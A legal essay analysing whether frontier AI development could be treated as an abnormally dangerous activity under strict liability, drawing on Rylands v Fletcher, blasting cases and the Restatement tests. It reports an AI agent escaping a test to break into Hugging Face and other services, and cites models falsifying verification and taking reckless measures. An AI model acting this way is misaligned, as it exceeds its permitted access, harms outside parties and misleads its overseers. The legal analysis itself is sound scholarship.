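# Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities: its moral grounds and their application to AI

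## The legal rule on dangerous activities

Strict liability is a duty to pay for harm one has caused, whether or not one was careless. It belongs to tort law, the part of private law that lets injured people sue whoever injured them. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, where judges made much of the private law case by case, strict liability is an exception. The ordinary rule for accidents is negligence, under which people pay only for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. But for a short list of activities, such as blasting rock, storing explosives in towns and keeping tigers, courts order defendants to pay even if they took reasonable care. American lawyers now call most of these activities "abnormally dangerous", though the Illinois Courts' model jury instructions still use the older word, "ultrahazardous". Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung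 (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts seldom add to the list, and ask whether developing the most capable AI models could ever join it.

### Strict liability, negligence and blame

In a negligence trial, the judge usually tells the jury to compare the defendant with a reasonably careful person in the same circumstances. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed this comparison as a formula. *Strict Liability versus Negligence in Indiana Harbor* (Sykes, 2007) restates it: leaving out a precaution is negligent if B < PL, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident (strictly, the amount by which the precaution would lower it) and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a barrier costs a landowner $1,000 and cuts the chance of a $50,000 loss to a neighbour by one percentage point. The barrier would save only $500 in expected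 losses, so the landowner is not negligent for leaving it out. If the accident then happens, the neighbour bears the $50,000 loss under the negligence rule.

Under strict liability, the landowner pays the $50,000, and the parties don't need to argue about the barrier. According to CALI's *Introduction to Strict Liability*, an American casebook chapter, the claimant has to prove an act, a harm and a causal link between them.

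The two rules therefore differ on residual risk, the risk that remains after all reasonable precautions. Lewis & Clark Law School's teaching handout *Strict Liability* gives the example of a farmer who burns off the dry straw on 50 acres and takes every sensible step to stop the fire at the boundary. Such fires still escape about one time in ten, and when they do, the damage next door is likely to be substantial. A farmer who burns carefully once a year has roughly a two-in-three chance of setting fire to a neighbour's land at least once in a decade. Under negligence law, the neighbours bear all of that damage.

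Strict liability also differs from absolute liability, which allows no defences. Judges in the older blasting cases often wrote "absolute" where lawyers today would write "strict", but nearly every version of the rule has some defences. An American claimant who carelessly contributed to the accident loses a matching share of the damages, and one who knowingly accepted the danger may recover nothing. According to *Section 16.26 Restatement (Second) of Torts § 522* (2016), a guide to Missouri law, the defendant still pays when an animal, a force of nature or a reckless third party set off the harm. The guide adds that the American rule leaves open whether the defendant pays when the third party acted on purpose. English judges have been more willing to accept outside causes as an excuse. In 1871, one of them thought that a rat gnawing through a wooden gutter box was an act of God, which excused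 the defendant.

A court can order a defendant to pay under this rule without blaming them. For example, it can hold a blaster liable even if it thinks the blasting was lawful, skilful and worth doing.

### A reservoir and a coal mine

The modern rule starts with a flood in Lancashire in 1860–61. John Rylands and Jehu Horrocks had engineers build a reservoir to supply their mill. Disused mine workings ran under the site, with five shafts filled long before with soil and rubbish. Thomas Fletcher was mining coal nearby, and his tunnels had already broken into the same workings. As the reservoir filled, the weight of the water burst the shafts, and the water ran through the workings into Fletcher's mine.

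The engineer and the contractor had apparently noticed the filled-in shafts but took less care than they could have. Rylands and Horrocks, the mill owners, took no part in the works and did not know of any weakness in them. Fletcher sued for negligence and lost in the first court by two judges to one. He then argued on appeal that the mill owners should pay even if they had not been negligent. The Court of Exchequer Chamber unanimously agreed with him in 1866, and the House of Lords upheld the decision in *Rylands v Fletcher* in 1868.

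Mr Justice Blackburn, speaking for the Exchequer Chamber, said that someone who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land and keeps there a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". If it escapes, he is liable for the damage that naturally follows. Blackburn's examples were cattle that eat a neighbour's corn, filth that seeps from a privy into the cellar next door, and fumes from an alkali works. He allowed an excuse if the victim caused the escape, and perhaps if an act of God did.

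Blackburn thought the rule "seems on principle just" for several reasons. The neighbour is not at fault. The owner brought the thing onto his land, and it could have done no harm had he not. He also knew that it would do harm if it got loose. The rule itself also refers to a person acting for his own purposes. Some of these reasons can apply without the others. A town that builds a reservoir for the free use of everyone around it has brought in the water and knows the danger, but has no private gain to set against the neighbour's loss.

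In the House of Lords, Lord Cairns explained the rule in his own terms, then said he entirely agreed with Blackburn. If water had gathered through the "natural" use of the land and drained into Fletcher's mine, Fletcher could not have complained, and it would have been up to him to leave a barrier of coal. The mill owners were liable because they had put their land to a "non-natural use" by bringing in water that was not there before. Read literally, "non-natural use" covers anything a person brings onto land. Later judges took it to mean something closer to an unusual use, and most of the argument over *Rylands* since then has been about how unusual the use must be.

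Lord Cranworth went further than either. He thought it obviously just that a person who causes damage to another in managing his own affairs, "however innocently", should bear the loss. That principle would make strict liability the general rule for accidents, and English law did not adopt it.

In March 1864, while Fletcher's case was still under way, the Bradfield reservoir near Sheffield burst and about 250 people died. Lord Hoffmann recalled the disaster in the House of Lords' *Transco plc v. Stockport Metropolitan Borough Council* (2003) and interpreted the rule as a response to public anxiety about reservoirs. In his view, the judges had to state it in general terms because they worked by principle and precedent.

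### Blasting and wild animals

In the United States, explosives became the standard example. On June 10, 1895, at Irvington, New York, two contractors blew up a large elm on Dr Carroll Dunham's land. The blast threw the stump more than 400 feet onto a public road, where it killed nineteen-year-old Annie Harten. These facts come from the New York Appellate Division's opinion in *Sullivan v. Dunham* (1896). When the case reached the New York Court of Appeals (1900), the judges accepted that the blast had a lawful purpose and that nobody had been negligent, but still held the defendants liable. They relied on an older case in which a canal company's blasting had knocked down a man's front steps. They reasoned that if the law protected a house from flying rock regardless of care, it had to protect a person on the highway at least as well, since "the safety of the person is more sacred than the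 safety of property".

The court treated the flying stump as a trespass, a direct physical invasion. But a blast can also wreck a building through shock waves alone, and for that kind of damage New York still required proof of negligence. The New York Court of Appeals dropped that requirement in *Spano v. Perini Corp* (1969). Contractors digging a tunnel for the city had set off 194 sticks of dynamite in one day at a site 125 feet from Ann Spano's garage in Brooklyn. The trial judge awarded her about $4,400, and $329 to a man whose car was in the garage for repair. Neither had tried to show that the contractors were careless.

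An 1893 decision stood in their way. The judges in that case had feared that liability would in effect forbid landowners to blast, and so hold back the building of towns and cities. Chief Judge Fuld's answer in *Spano* is the clearest short statement of the rule's logic. Nobody was asking the court to stop the blasting. The question was who should bear the cost of the damage, "the person who engaged in the dangerous activity or the innocent neighbor". Blasting carries a substantial risk however carefully it is done, and Fuld saw no reason to let anyone impose that risk on people near by without answering for it. (The court still sent the case back, because the contractors disputed that their dynamite had cracked the walls. Strict liability removes the argument about care. It leaves the argument about cause.)

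The law on animals follows a similar pattern, and writers on AI liability often use it as an analogy. In American law, the owner of a wild animal is strictly liable for physical harm it does. An animal is wild if it belongs to a category that is not generally domesticated and is likely to injure people unless restrained, so a tiger hand-reared from birth is still wild. A dog's owner is strictly liable only if the owner knew or had reason to know that the dog had dangerous tendencies abnormal for dogs, and the harm came from those tendencies. Owners are also strictly liable for livestock that stray onto a neighbour's land, but not for straying dogs or cats.

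### The American tests

Most American courts take their wording from the *Restatements of Torts*, summaries of judge-made law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, practitioners and professors. A *Restatement* is not binding until a court adopts it. Section 520 of the second series, from the 1970s, lists six factors for courts to consider when deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous. Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and a founder of the economic analysis of law, explained them through an 1822 New York case in which a balloonist landed in a vegetable garden and had to pay for the crop trampled by the crowd that ran to help him.

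- (a) "existence of a high degree of risk of some harm" to other people, their land or their chattels (movable goods). Balloon flights of the time were very likely to end in damage to somebody.
- (b) "likelihood that the harm that results from it will be great". The balloon might have landed on the crowd.
- (c) "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care". The craft was too young for care to prevent such accidents.
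- (d) "extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage". Few people went up in balloons, so a court had no ground to presume the activity valuable in spite of its dangers.
- (e) "inappropriateness of the activity to the place where it is carried on". The flight was over a crowded city with thinly peopled country all around it.
- (f) the extent to which the activity's "value to the community is outweighed by its dangerous attributes". A pleasure flight had little to set against the danger.

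Courts weigh these factors together, with no fixed order of importance, and similar facts can lead to different results in different states, as they have with pile driving. In *Gallagher v. H.V. Pierhomes, LLC* (2008), builders had driven piles into Baltimore harbour for 58 townhouses, and a jury found that the vibrations did $55,189.14 of damage to a house 325 feet away, built shortly before the War of 1812. The builders had permits, engineering studies and seismic monitors, which recorded only one vibration over the agreed limit. The Maryland Court of Special Appeals refused to impose strict liability. It noted that the highest courts of Connecticut and Minnesota had imposed it for pile driving, which they likened to blasting, but that Maryland courts treat the location of the activity as the most important factor.

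The third *Restatement* reduces the six factors to two conditions. Under § 20, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates "a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when reasonable care ..." and "is not one of common usage". "All actors" includes the potential victims, so a danger that they could remove by taking ordinary care does not count.

Replacing the six factors with two conditions matters in some cases. The Lewis & Clark handout describes a hypothetical factory that makes components essential to the modern economy, in a town that is almost all residential. The factory must occasionally open its chemical bins, and on a windy day toxic fumes may drift over the neighbours. Under the six factors, the factory's value would weigh in its favour and its location against it, but neither is among the two conditions. In the example of the farmer with the straw, a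 one-in-ten chance of a large fire looks "highly significant", so the farmer's liability would probably depend on whether burning off straw is common practice.

That second condition, common usage, is the most disputed part of the test. Some theorists think it partly reflects reciprocity, the idea that people who expose one another to similar risks owe each other nothing for them. Shavell (2024), an economist of law at Harvard, calls the condition ill-advised because it exempts every common activity from strict liability, no matter how dangerous. Shavell's examples of common activities include hunting, construction and the transmission of natural gas. Shavell also writes that the first *Restatement*'s drafters appear to have invented the condition.

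### Where the rule stops

Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous. The Washington Supreme Court applied this limit in a well-known case, *Foster v. Preston Mill Co.* (1954). A logging company was blasting a road two and a quarter miles from a mink ranch during the whelping season, when mother mink are very excitable. The vibrations disturbed the mink, and many killed their kittens. After thirty-five or forty kittens had died, the ranch's manager told the company, which continued blasting but reduced its usual charge from nineteen or twenty sticks to fourteen. The trial judge awarded the rancher $1,953.68 for the kittens that died after the warning.

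The Supreme Court reversed, though nobody doubted that the blasting had disturbed the mink. The judges said that blasting is ultrahazardous because of flying debris and the direct effect of shock on people and property. A moderate tremor two miles away was an ordinary part of life in the district, and the loss came from the "exceedingly nervous disposition of mink". The rancher could not use strict liability to recover for a loss caused by the unusual sensitivity of his business, but he might still have won on another theory, such as trespass or breach of a statute on blasting near fur farms.

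A second limit comes from the factor about reasonable care. In January 1979 a railway tank car at a yard south of Chicago leaked four thousand gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable chemical. About three thousand residents had to leave their homes, and the Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad, which ran the yard, faced a clean-up bill of just under $1 million. The railroad sued American Cyanamid, which had made and shipped the chemical. The trial court imposed strict liability, largely because the yard was next to a residential area. The federal appeals court reversed that ruling in 1990, in an opinion by Posner.

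Posner started from factor (c). Negligence is the baseline, and where care would have prevented the accident, the threat of a negligence suit is enough to make people take that care. The acrylonitrile spilled because somebody had failed to maintain the tank car properly, not because the chemical corrodes tanks, and the danger of a spill is negligible if such cars are maintained. On this view, strict liability is justified where more care is futile and accidents can be reduced only by moving the activity, changing it or doing less of it. Rerouting the chemical around cities was unrealistic, since American freight lines meet in big cities and a detour may be longer and use worse track. Posner added that the misplaced activity might even be the housing, and compared it to building a home between the runways at O'Hare, Chicago's airport.

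Sykes thinks the result in *Indiana Harbor* was sensible but doubts the court's reasoning. The railroad was in the business of moving dangerous chemicals and was linked to the shipper by a chain of contracts, so a court could have said more simply that the railroad had accepted the risk. The case is therefore weaker authority than its fame suggests when the victim is a stranger, such as a blaster's neighbour, who has made no such agreement. But its main point, that the case for strict liability is weak if ordinary care would remove nearly all of the danger, applies to strangers too.

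English judges have cut their own rule back much further. In the House of Lords case *Cambridge Water Company v. Eastern Counties Leather plc* (1993), solvent from a tannery floor had seeped into a borehole 1.3 miles away. The tannery avoided paying more than £1 million because nobody at the time could have foreseen that kind of damage. *Transco* then confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous things in extraordinary uses of land and excluded claims for personal injury. The rule also does not normally cover works that Parliament has authorised, so it would not have helped those whose land the Bradfield reservoir flooded. Counsel in *Transco* could not find any claimant who had won under the rule since the Second World War. Several of the judges preferred to leave any wider strict liability to Parliament, which can specify the activities covered. German law takes this approach, with separate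 statutes that impose liability without fault for railways, motor vehicles, nuclear plants and other listed dangers.

### Why the careful blaster should pay

In the Brooklyn garage case, the contractors were doing lawful work on a tunnel for the city, and nobody proved that they had been careless. Ann Spano owned the garage, which was 125 feet away. If the dynamite cracked her walls, either she or the contractors had to bear the cost, even though neither seemed to be at fault.

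For such cases, Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr., later a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in *The Common Law* (1881) that a loss from accident should lie where it falls unless there is a reason to move it. Making one person pay another requires courts, lawyers and the force of the state, and it only transfers the loss. Anyone who wants to move the loss must therefore give a reason. The usual reason is that the person who caused the loss was at fault, which doesn't apply to the careful blaster.

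Lord Cranworth had assumed the opposite default thirteen years earlier. Early American private law also leaned towards compensation, according to *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article on the history and theory of the rule, and nineteenth-century judges moved to negligence partly because they feared for the new industries. Holmes's default prevailed, and strict liability became the rule that needed explaining. Economists have offered explanations. Scholars who think tort law exists to put right the wrongs people do each other have found this harder, the article observes, because they cannot say what wrong someone who blasts with reasonable care has done.

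A justification for strict liability must explain why the blaster, rather than the garage owner, should bear the loss, without also making every careful driver liable when a tyre bursts. The blaster's wealth or insurance cannot be the reason, since the garage owner may also be rich and insured. If the justification does extend to careful drivers, its defenders must say that the law draws its line in the wrong place, as Shavell does of common usage.

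## Does frontier AI development fit the legal category?

*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026) reads current law as clearly applying only one form of tort liability, negligence, to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It also argues, with some reservations, for keeping negligence as the main standard. Others would hold these companies strictly liable, as the law does people who use explosives or keep tigers. Weil makes that comparison directly in *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*.

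Nobody seems to have argued in court yet that frontier AI development is abnormally dangerous, though Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, wrote in late July that it was a matter of time before someone did. Many of the early suits that Ramakrishnan collects concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged a suicide or fed a user's delusions. One open issue in such suits is whether a model is a "product", which would bring in the special rules on defective goods. A federal court in Florida let one of these cases, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, go forward in 2025, and by January 2026 the defendants had agreed to settle.

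### The four activities

Both *Restatement* tests apply to an "activity", and "developing frontier AI" is a loose name for at least four.

Training is the computation that produces a model. A developer first trains the model on much of the text on the internet, then further to improve skills such as programming. The result is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters. While the weights sit unused on the developer's machines, the main danger to outsiders is that a thief, a disloyal employee or a hostile state takes them. Training is the closest of the four to the Lancashire reservoir because the developer has made and stored something that may do harm if it gets out.

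Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own model inside the company, whether or not it also releases the model publicly. Developers do this mainly to speed up AI research, and also to test and monitor other models. A model that can write programs and carry out long plans may reach outsiders through the company's network connections, even if nobody outside has bought or downloaded it. The developer is both maker and user, much like a contractor who mixes and fires his own explosives.

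In a hosted release, the public uses the model through an app or a programming interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The developer can refuse requests, watch for abuse, withdraw the model and choose who gets access first. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic offered one powerful model to selected parties, including custodians of critical infrastructure, before releasing it more widely.

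In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's parameters so that anyone can run or alter it. Outside researchers can then study its inner workings, which they generally can't do through an interface. But the developer gives up control of the copies, and users can remove the safeguards.

Writers differ over which of these they mean. Weil usually refers to "training and deploying" frontier models together. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* limits the category to systems "with unpredictable and uncontrollable properties". Porcaro means testing or using a model, and would let a claimant recover in full from either the company that hosts it or the person who uses it. The choice matters because a court could reasonably find internal deployment abnormally dangerous but not hosted release, or the reverse.

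### The risk that care leaves behind

The third *Restatement*'s first condition is that an activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm despite reasonable care. This condition largely overlaps with the first three factors in the second *Restatement*.

Developers' own statements make foreseeability the easiest part to prove. In 2023 several companies signed commitments at the White House to test their models for misuse, including whether they might make weapons easier to develop. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it wrote that without safeguards the model's abilities in areas like cybersecurity "could be misused to cause serious damage". Developers also told METR, which evaluates AI models, that they had seen models "falsifying verification" and taking "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks. Ramakrishnan cites all of these.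 A frontier developer whose model helped someone attack a power grid could hardly argue, as the English tannery successfully did, that nobody could have foreseen the damage.

These statements prove less about residual risk. Anthropic's sentence is about a model without safeguards, and the company released Fable 5 with them. (There is also a cost to using such statements as evidence. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of liability, under any rule, gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose the risks of their models.)

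Porcaro argues that guardrails on these models are bound to be imperfect, because the models are complex, do not behave the same way every time, and accept whatever people type into them. Some risk to digital infrastructure will therefore remain whatever the developer does. This seems right, but careful driving also leaves some risk. A claimant would have to show that the remaining risk is highly significant, and Porcaro does not estimate its size.

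Weil makes the most careful case for classifying frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Weil thinks the evidence supports the view that, even with reasonable care, the risk of catastrophe from misuse or misalignment (a model pursuing goals its developers did not intend) may remain "highly significant". But Weil expects this point to be controversial, and admits that classifying any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation".

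An earlier paper, Henson's *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (2024), compared AI with nuclear energy because the creators of both admitted that they did not fully understand how much harm their inventions could do. Henson then applied the six factors to a program that American health-care providers used to pick out patients for extra care, and which favoured White patients over Black ones, and concluded that it arguably qualified as abnormally dangerous. The program was a predictive tool with one job, so this conclusion is weak evidence about whether a model that can write software, give medical advice and run other programs would qualify.

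Henson's reason for wanting strict liability applies to such models, but it also makes strict liability harder to establish. If nobody can predict what an AI system will do, a claimant will struggle to show which danger the developer should have guarded against, so negligence is a poor remedy. The same unpredictability makes it harder to call the harm foreseeable, as the third *Restatement* requires. The law on tigers suggests a solution. A tiger's owner can't predict whom it will bite, or when, but knows that tigers bite. Frontier developers are in a similar position with hacking and weapons, which they test for, but not with kinds of harm that nobody has thought of.

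The phrase "reasonable care" raises a further difficulty. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury may find that a developer was careless to release a model at all because it was too dangerous. If care includes the decision to release, negligence already covers every unjustified release, and the risk that remains despite reasonable care comes only from releases that were justified, all things considered. Ramakrishnan thinks the case for strict liability "will largely evaporate" at this point. Yet the Brooklyn tunnel contractors were carefully carrying out a justified activity, and the New York court held that blasters in their position must pay.

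The doctrine requires physical harm, and the second *Restatement* similarly refers to harm to people, land or chattels. An engineered disease or a sabotaged water plant would qualify, but a fraud or a leak of private records probably would not. Porcaro concedes that this is an obstacle, since much of the harm now at issue is financial loss and stolen data. He thinks courts might extend the doctrine to such losses, especially where an attack on computers has physical effects, and that state legislatures could do the same by statute.

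### Common usage, place and value

Training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources, so only a handful of companies do it. Weil concludes that this satisfies the second condition of the third *Restatement*, because training and deploying such models are "clearly not activities of common usage", at least with current technology. If so, whether frontier AI development fits the category depends on how much risk remains despite reasonable care.

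But whether an activity is common may depend on how far it reaches into people's lives rather than on how many companies do it. Shavell gives the transmission of natural gas as an example of a common activity, which is therefore exempt from strict liability. Few firms transmit gas, but the activity is common because pipes run under so many streets and so many people depend on them. By that measure, training and internal deployment are still rare, while hosted release looks more like the gas supply every year.

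Highly dangerous capabilities will probably spread as more developers, many of them outside the United States, learn to produce them. As that happens, Ramakrishnan argues, it will become harder to maintain that building models with these capabilities is uncommon. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the company's newest model, which had strong hacking abilities, as "not a special model". Clark expected other companies to match it soon, and Chinese open-source models to do so within a year and a half. Under the third *Restatement* a common activity can't be abnormally dangerous, so frontier AI could qualify one year and stop qualifying a few years later, even though more people would then be exposed to the same danger from more sources. That would be strange, and it gives as much reason to doubt the requirement that the activity be uncommon as to doubt that frontier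 AI development fits the category.

The second *Restatement* treats common usage as one of six factors, including two that the third leaves out. The first is whether the activity is appropriate to its location. Blasting is more acceptable in a desert than beside a garage, but an AI agent can cause damage wherever there is a network connection. Maryland courts treat location as the most important factor, so a claimant there would have to begin with the factor that suits software least. Henson proposed dropping both location and common usage for AI. A court could instead treat the network as the location, so that testing a hacking agent on machines connected to the internet would be less appropriate than testing it on an isolated network.

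The other extra factor is the activity's value to the community. Developers have a strong argument here, though it differs for each activity. Ramakrishnan suggests that even if fully autonomous agents turned out to do more harm than good, models that diagnose illness would probably still be worth having. Open-weight release has supporters too. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote in 2024 that the security community generally thought open-sourcing security tools helped defenders more than attackers. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) accepts that AI may bring large benefits to people who don't pay for them, but proposes that governments reward those benefits with grants, tax credits and prizes while developers still pay for the harm. Under the second *Restatement*, a judge could not separate benefits from liability so neatly, because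 the activity's value bears on whether strict liability applies at all.

### Sellers, capabilities and analogies

American courts have generally refused to impose strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities on sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), a handgun case, the Oregon Supreme Court required the danger to be "inherent in the activity itself". According to a comment in the third *Restatement*, the danger of guns comes from their improper use, not their sale. Ramakrishnan considers this a serious obstacle to including AI in the category.

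How serious depends on the activity. A developer that publishes its weights is in roughly the position of the gun seller: it hands over the thing, and someone else decides what to do with it. A hosted developer is harder to place. Its customers choose the task, but its own servers carry the task out, so a claimant could compare it to a blasting contractor who sets charges where clients ask. The rule about sellers has no application to internal deployment, where there is no sale. It also gives little help to a developer whose model does harm in ordinary use without anybody misusing it. (Harm that third parties do on purpose raises problems of its own, about causation.)

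A legislature could avoid the rule about sellers by making developers strictly liable only for harm from abnormally dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan accepts that the ability to design new pathogens would fit that description and that the ability to send e-mails very efficiently would not. The line is harder to draw among hacking skills. A model might be able to carry out a multi-step attack on critical infrastructure on its own, which could kill thousands of people. It might also be able to find flaws in sophisticated code, or in simple code. Each of these skills carries a significantly lower risk of serious harm than the one before, but Ramakrishnan sees no deep conceptual distinction between them. The only sensible way to divide them is to ask how much caution each requires and how good the reasons for releasing it are, which a jury in a negligence case considers openly.

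The same skill both protects and endangers people, because defenders look for flaws to repair and attackers look for the same flaws to break in. The economist Joshua Gans starts from this fact in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Gans on Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (2026), and models a provider that sells one service to productive users, attackers and defenders.

The objection that the line is hard to draw has some force against a rule that lists capabilities, but less against the common-law category, which judges have never sharply defined. Courts in Maryland and Connecticut, for example, disagreed about whether pile driving belongs in it. Anyone who accepts that vagueness for construction work needs a further reason to reject it for AI. Ramakrishnan argues that a mistake would do more damage with AI, because developers who must pay for every harm from a borderline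 capability may withhold it from the many people who would use it well.

*Some underrated reasons why the AI safety community should…*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many AI safety researchers publish, argues that advocates of strict liability compare AI with trains, nuclear power, industrial chemicals and dynamite without explaining which similarities matter. AI systems, for example, can act autonomously, unlike the others. The essay also argues that when judges recognised the danger of reservoirs and blasting, the harm had already happened and was undisputed. When the essay was written, AI had caused no global catastrophe, and there was no consensus among experts or the public that it would. The essay's final objection is that the older activities mostly served those who carried them on, while AI could benefit society at large.

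The point about autonomy is weaker than it looks, because a tiger is also autonomous and its keeper is strictly liable for the harm it does. The point about history fits *Rylands*, which the courts decided in the years around the Bradfield disaster. But neither *Restatement* requires a past disaster or a consensus, and Congress passed a special liability scheme for nuclear accidents in 1957, when commercial nuclear power was new. If public benefit were an excuse, the contractors in Brooklyn would have escaped strict liability, because they were digging a tunnel for the public. The essay's best evidence is probably the lack of agreement about the size of the risk, since a judge must find the risk highly significant before applying the rule.

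The essay also calls it unfair to make developers pay for harm regardless of the precautions they took, partly because nobody yet knows how to guarantee a model's behaviour. Under both tests, however, that inability counts in favour of strict liability. If developers could guarantee a model's behaviour, care would remove the danger and liability for negligence would be enough.

The essay cited Weil in support, stating that even he thought it very unlikely that advanced AI would fit the legal definition. Weil replied that this misdescribed his view. He thinks a mechanical application of existing doctrine would probably leave AI out, but that courts should include it if they accept that advanced AI poses a significant risk of human extinction, because that would fit the reasons for the category. The two sides are therefore closer on current law than they first appear, but they differ on whether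 a judge should extend the category on the basis of those reasons.

### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, during a test, an OpenAI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As far as outsiders could tell at the time, it took something fairly harmless, the answers to a benchmark that measures skill at exploiting software flaws. Porcaro, drawing on Reuters, reports that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. On 28 July OpenAI disclosed that the agent had also got into several other services. Porcaro counted at least four breaches and called the episode a perfect example of why the law should treat advanced AI as ultrahazardous.

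OpenAI had deployed the model internally, so it could not rely on the rule about sellers. Nobody had misused the model. The harm was also of the right general type, since the danger of a hacking agent is that it may hack someone.

The other elements are less favourable to Porcaro's argument. He writes that OpenAI tested the model "with few safeguards". If ordinary precautions would have kept the agent inside the test, the case resembles that of the leaking tank car outside Chicago. On Posner's reasoning, the lack of safeguards would then be evidence of negligence and would weigh against strict liability.

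The type of loss is also a problem for Hugging Face's claim, because stolen benchmark answers are not physical harm. Hugging Face could argue that the test considers the risk and not the outcome, and that an agent capable of these break-ins could also have broken into a hospital. A court might agree and classify the activity as abnormally dangerous. But Hugging Face would still face the problem that defeated the mink rancher. If the risk of physical injury is what makes the activity abnormally dangerous, strict liability does not cover a data theft.

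Hugging Face has a somewhat stronger case under the second *Restatement*. Its servers are chattels, so it could try to present the intrusion as harm to them. Few organisations test agents of this strength, and a test with a route to the internet is arguably in the wrong place. OpenAI could reply that such tests have considerable value because they are one way to learn how dangerous a model is before releasing it. A judge could weigh these points either way.

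A negligence claim looks stronger on the facts about care, but negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely economic loss only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan calls the result a remedial black hole, in which a careless developer's AI sales agent could defraud a customer and nobody would be liable. Ramakrishnan proposes that judges borrow from the criminal law and the law of intentional wrongs. Developers would then owe a duty to take care that their agents do not do what would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it. Ramakrishnan frames this duty around models that a developer releases, but the reasoning seems to extend to an agent that escapes during a test. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness from the malfunction itself, without expert evidence of what went wrong.

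With those two changes, Hugging Face could probably reach a jury without strict liability. Porcaro makes the practical argument that strict liability saves judges from interpreting cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care is, and the second change would achieve part of that. But suppose OpenAI had isolated the test properly and watched it closely, and the agent had escaped through a flaw that no competent engineer could have known about. Negligence law would still leave the loss with Hugging Face. The two rules really differ in cases like this, and the July incident, as Porcaro describes it, was not one of them.

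### A model bill and the proposals in Congress

Legislatures need not wait for the courts or follow the *Restatements*. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published model legislation. The summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), sets out a narrow form of strict liability.

The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train and are powerful enough to cause a catastrophe. That much computation would take 30,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, about 39 days. Only the companies that train or control such models are liable under the bill. It exempts deployers, distributors, cloud providers, universities and end users from this liability, whereas Porcaro would include users. The bill also voids contracts that make smaller firms reimburse a frontier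 developer, and bars developers from arguing in their defense that a model acted on its own.

Strict liability would apply only to "catastrophic harm", which means any of the following, in a single event or over any twelve months:

- the deaths of at least 100 people;
- serious injury to at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- at least $1 billion of property damage.

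If several frontier developers contributed to the model, victims could collect the full amount from any of them, and the developers would then divide it according to how much each contributed to the harm. A company that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by altered versions of the model. This reverses the courts' usual leniency to sellers. But published weights stay in circulation after the five years, and ordinary law would govern any later catastrophe.

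The compute threshold also avoids the argument over common usage, because the bill covers every company above it, however many there are. But the threshold measures computation, not danger, so the bill needs the separate condition that the model be capable of causing a catastrophe.

The model bill's oddest provision would classify frontier development as ultrahazardous "but only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". Under the *Restatements*, a court classifies an activity by the risk it creates, and the defendant then pays for the damage, large or small. The man whose car was in Ann Spano's garage recovered $329 at trial. Under the model bill, two developers could run the same risk in the same way, but only the one whose model killed a hundred people would have carried on an ultrahazardous activity. If a model killed 99 people in an accident and did no other serious harm that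 year, their families would have to prove negligence or a defect. Yet a hundred unconnected deaths in twelve months might meet the threshold, even though they would not resemble a single disaster such as an explosion.

The provision makes more sense as a limit on the remedy. The drafters apparently wanted developers to pay for disasters without being strictly liable for every bad answer from a chatbot, and a threshold of harm does that. But the threshold is inconsistent with the comparison to blasting on which the institute's summary relies, because blasters are strictly liable even for damage as minor as cracked walls.

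The proposals in Congress mostly do not address that comparison. On 30 September 2026 Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on AI agents that hack into computer systems. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026), Hawley had announced a bill the day before. It would make AI firms liable for designing an agent recklessly and users liable for deploying one recklessly, and would apply the criminal penalties for hacking to both. Roll Call's report treated the bill as not yet introduced, but Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reported on the same day that Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced it.

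Recklessness is harder to prove than negligence because it usually means ignoring a known danger. The Hawley–Murphy bill, as described, would therefore demand more of a claimant than an ordinary negligence suit does, though it might cover losses that negligence law leaves out. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*, reported Hawley's broader view that AI developers should face product-liability standards, which in some cases do not depend on fault. At the hearing, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers.

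A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). An older Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would let people sue developers under rules modelled on product liability. Any of these that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse. At the end of October Weil was still arguing, in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026), that the existing rules needed changing.

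### Why the tests need a purpose

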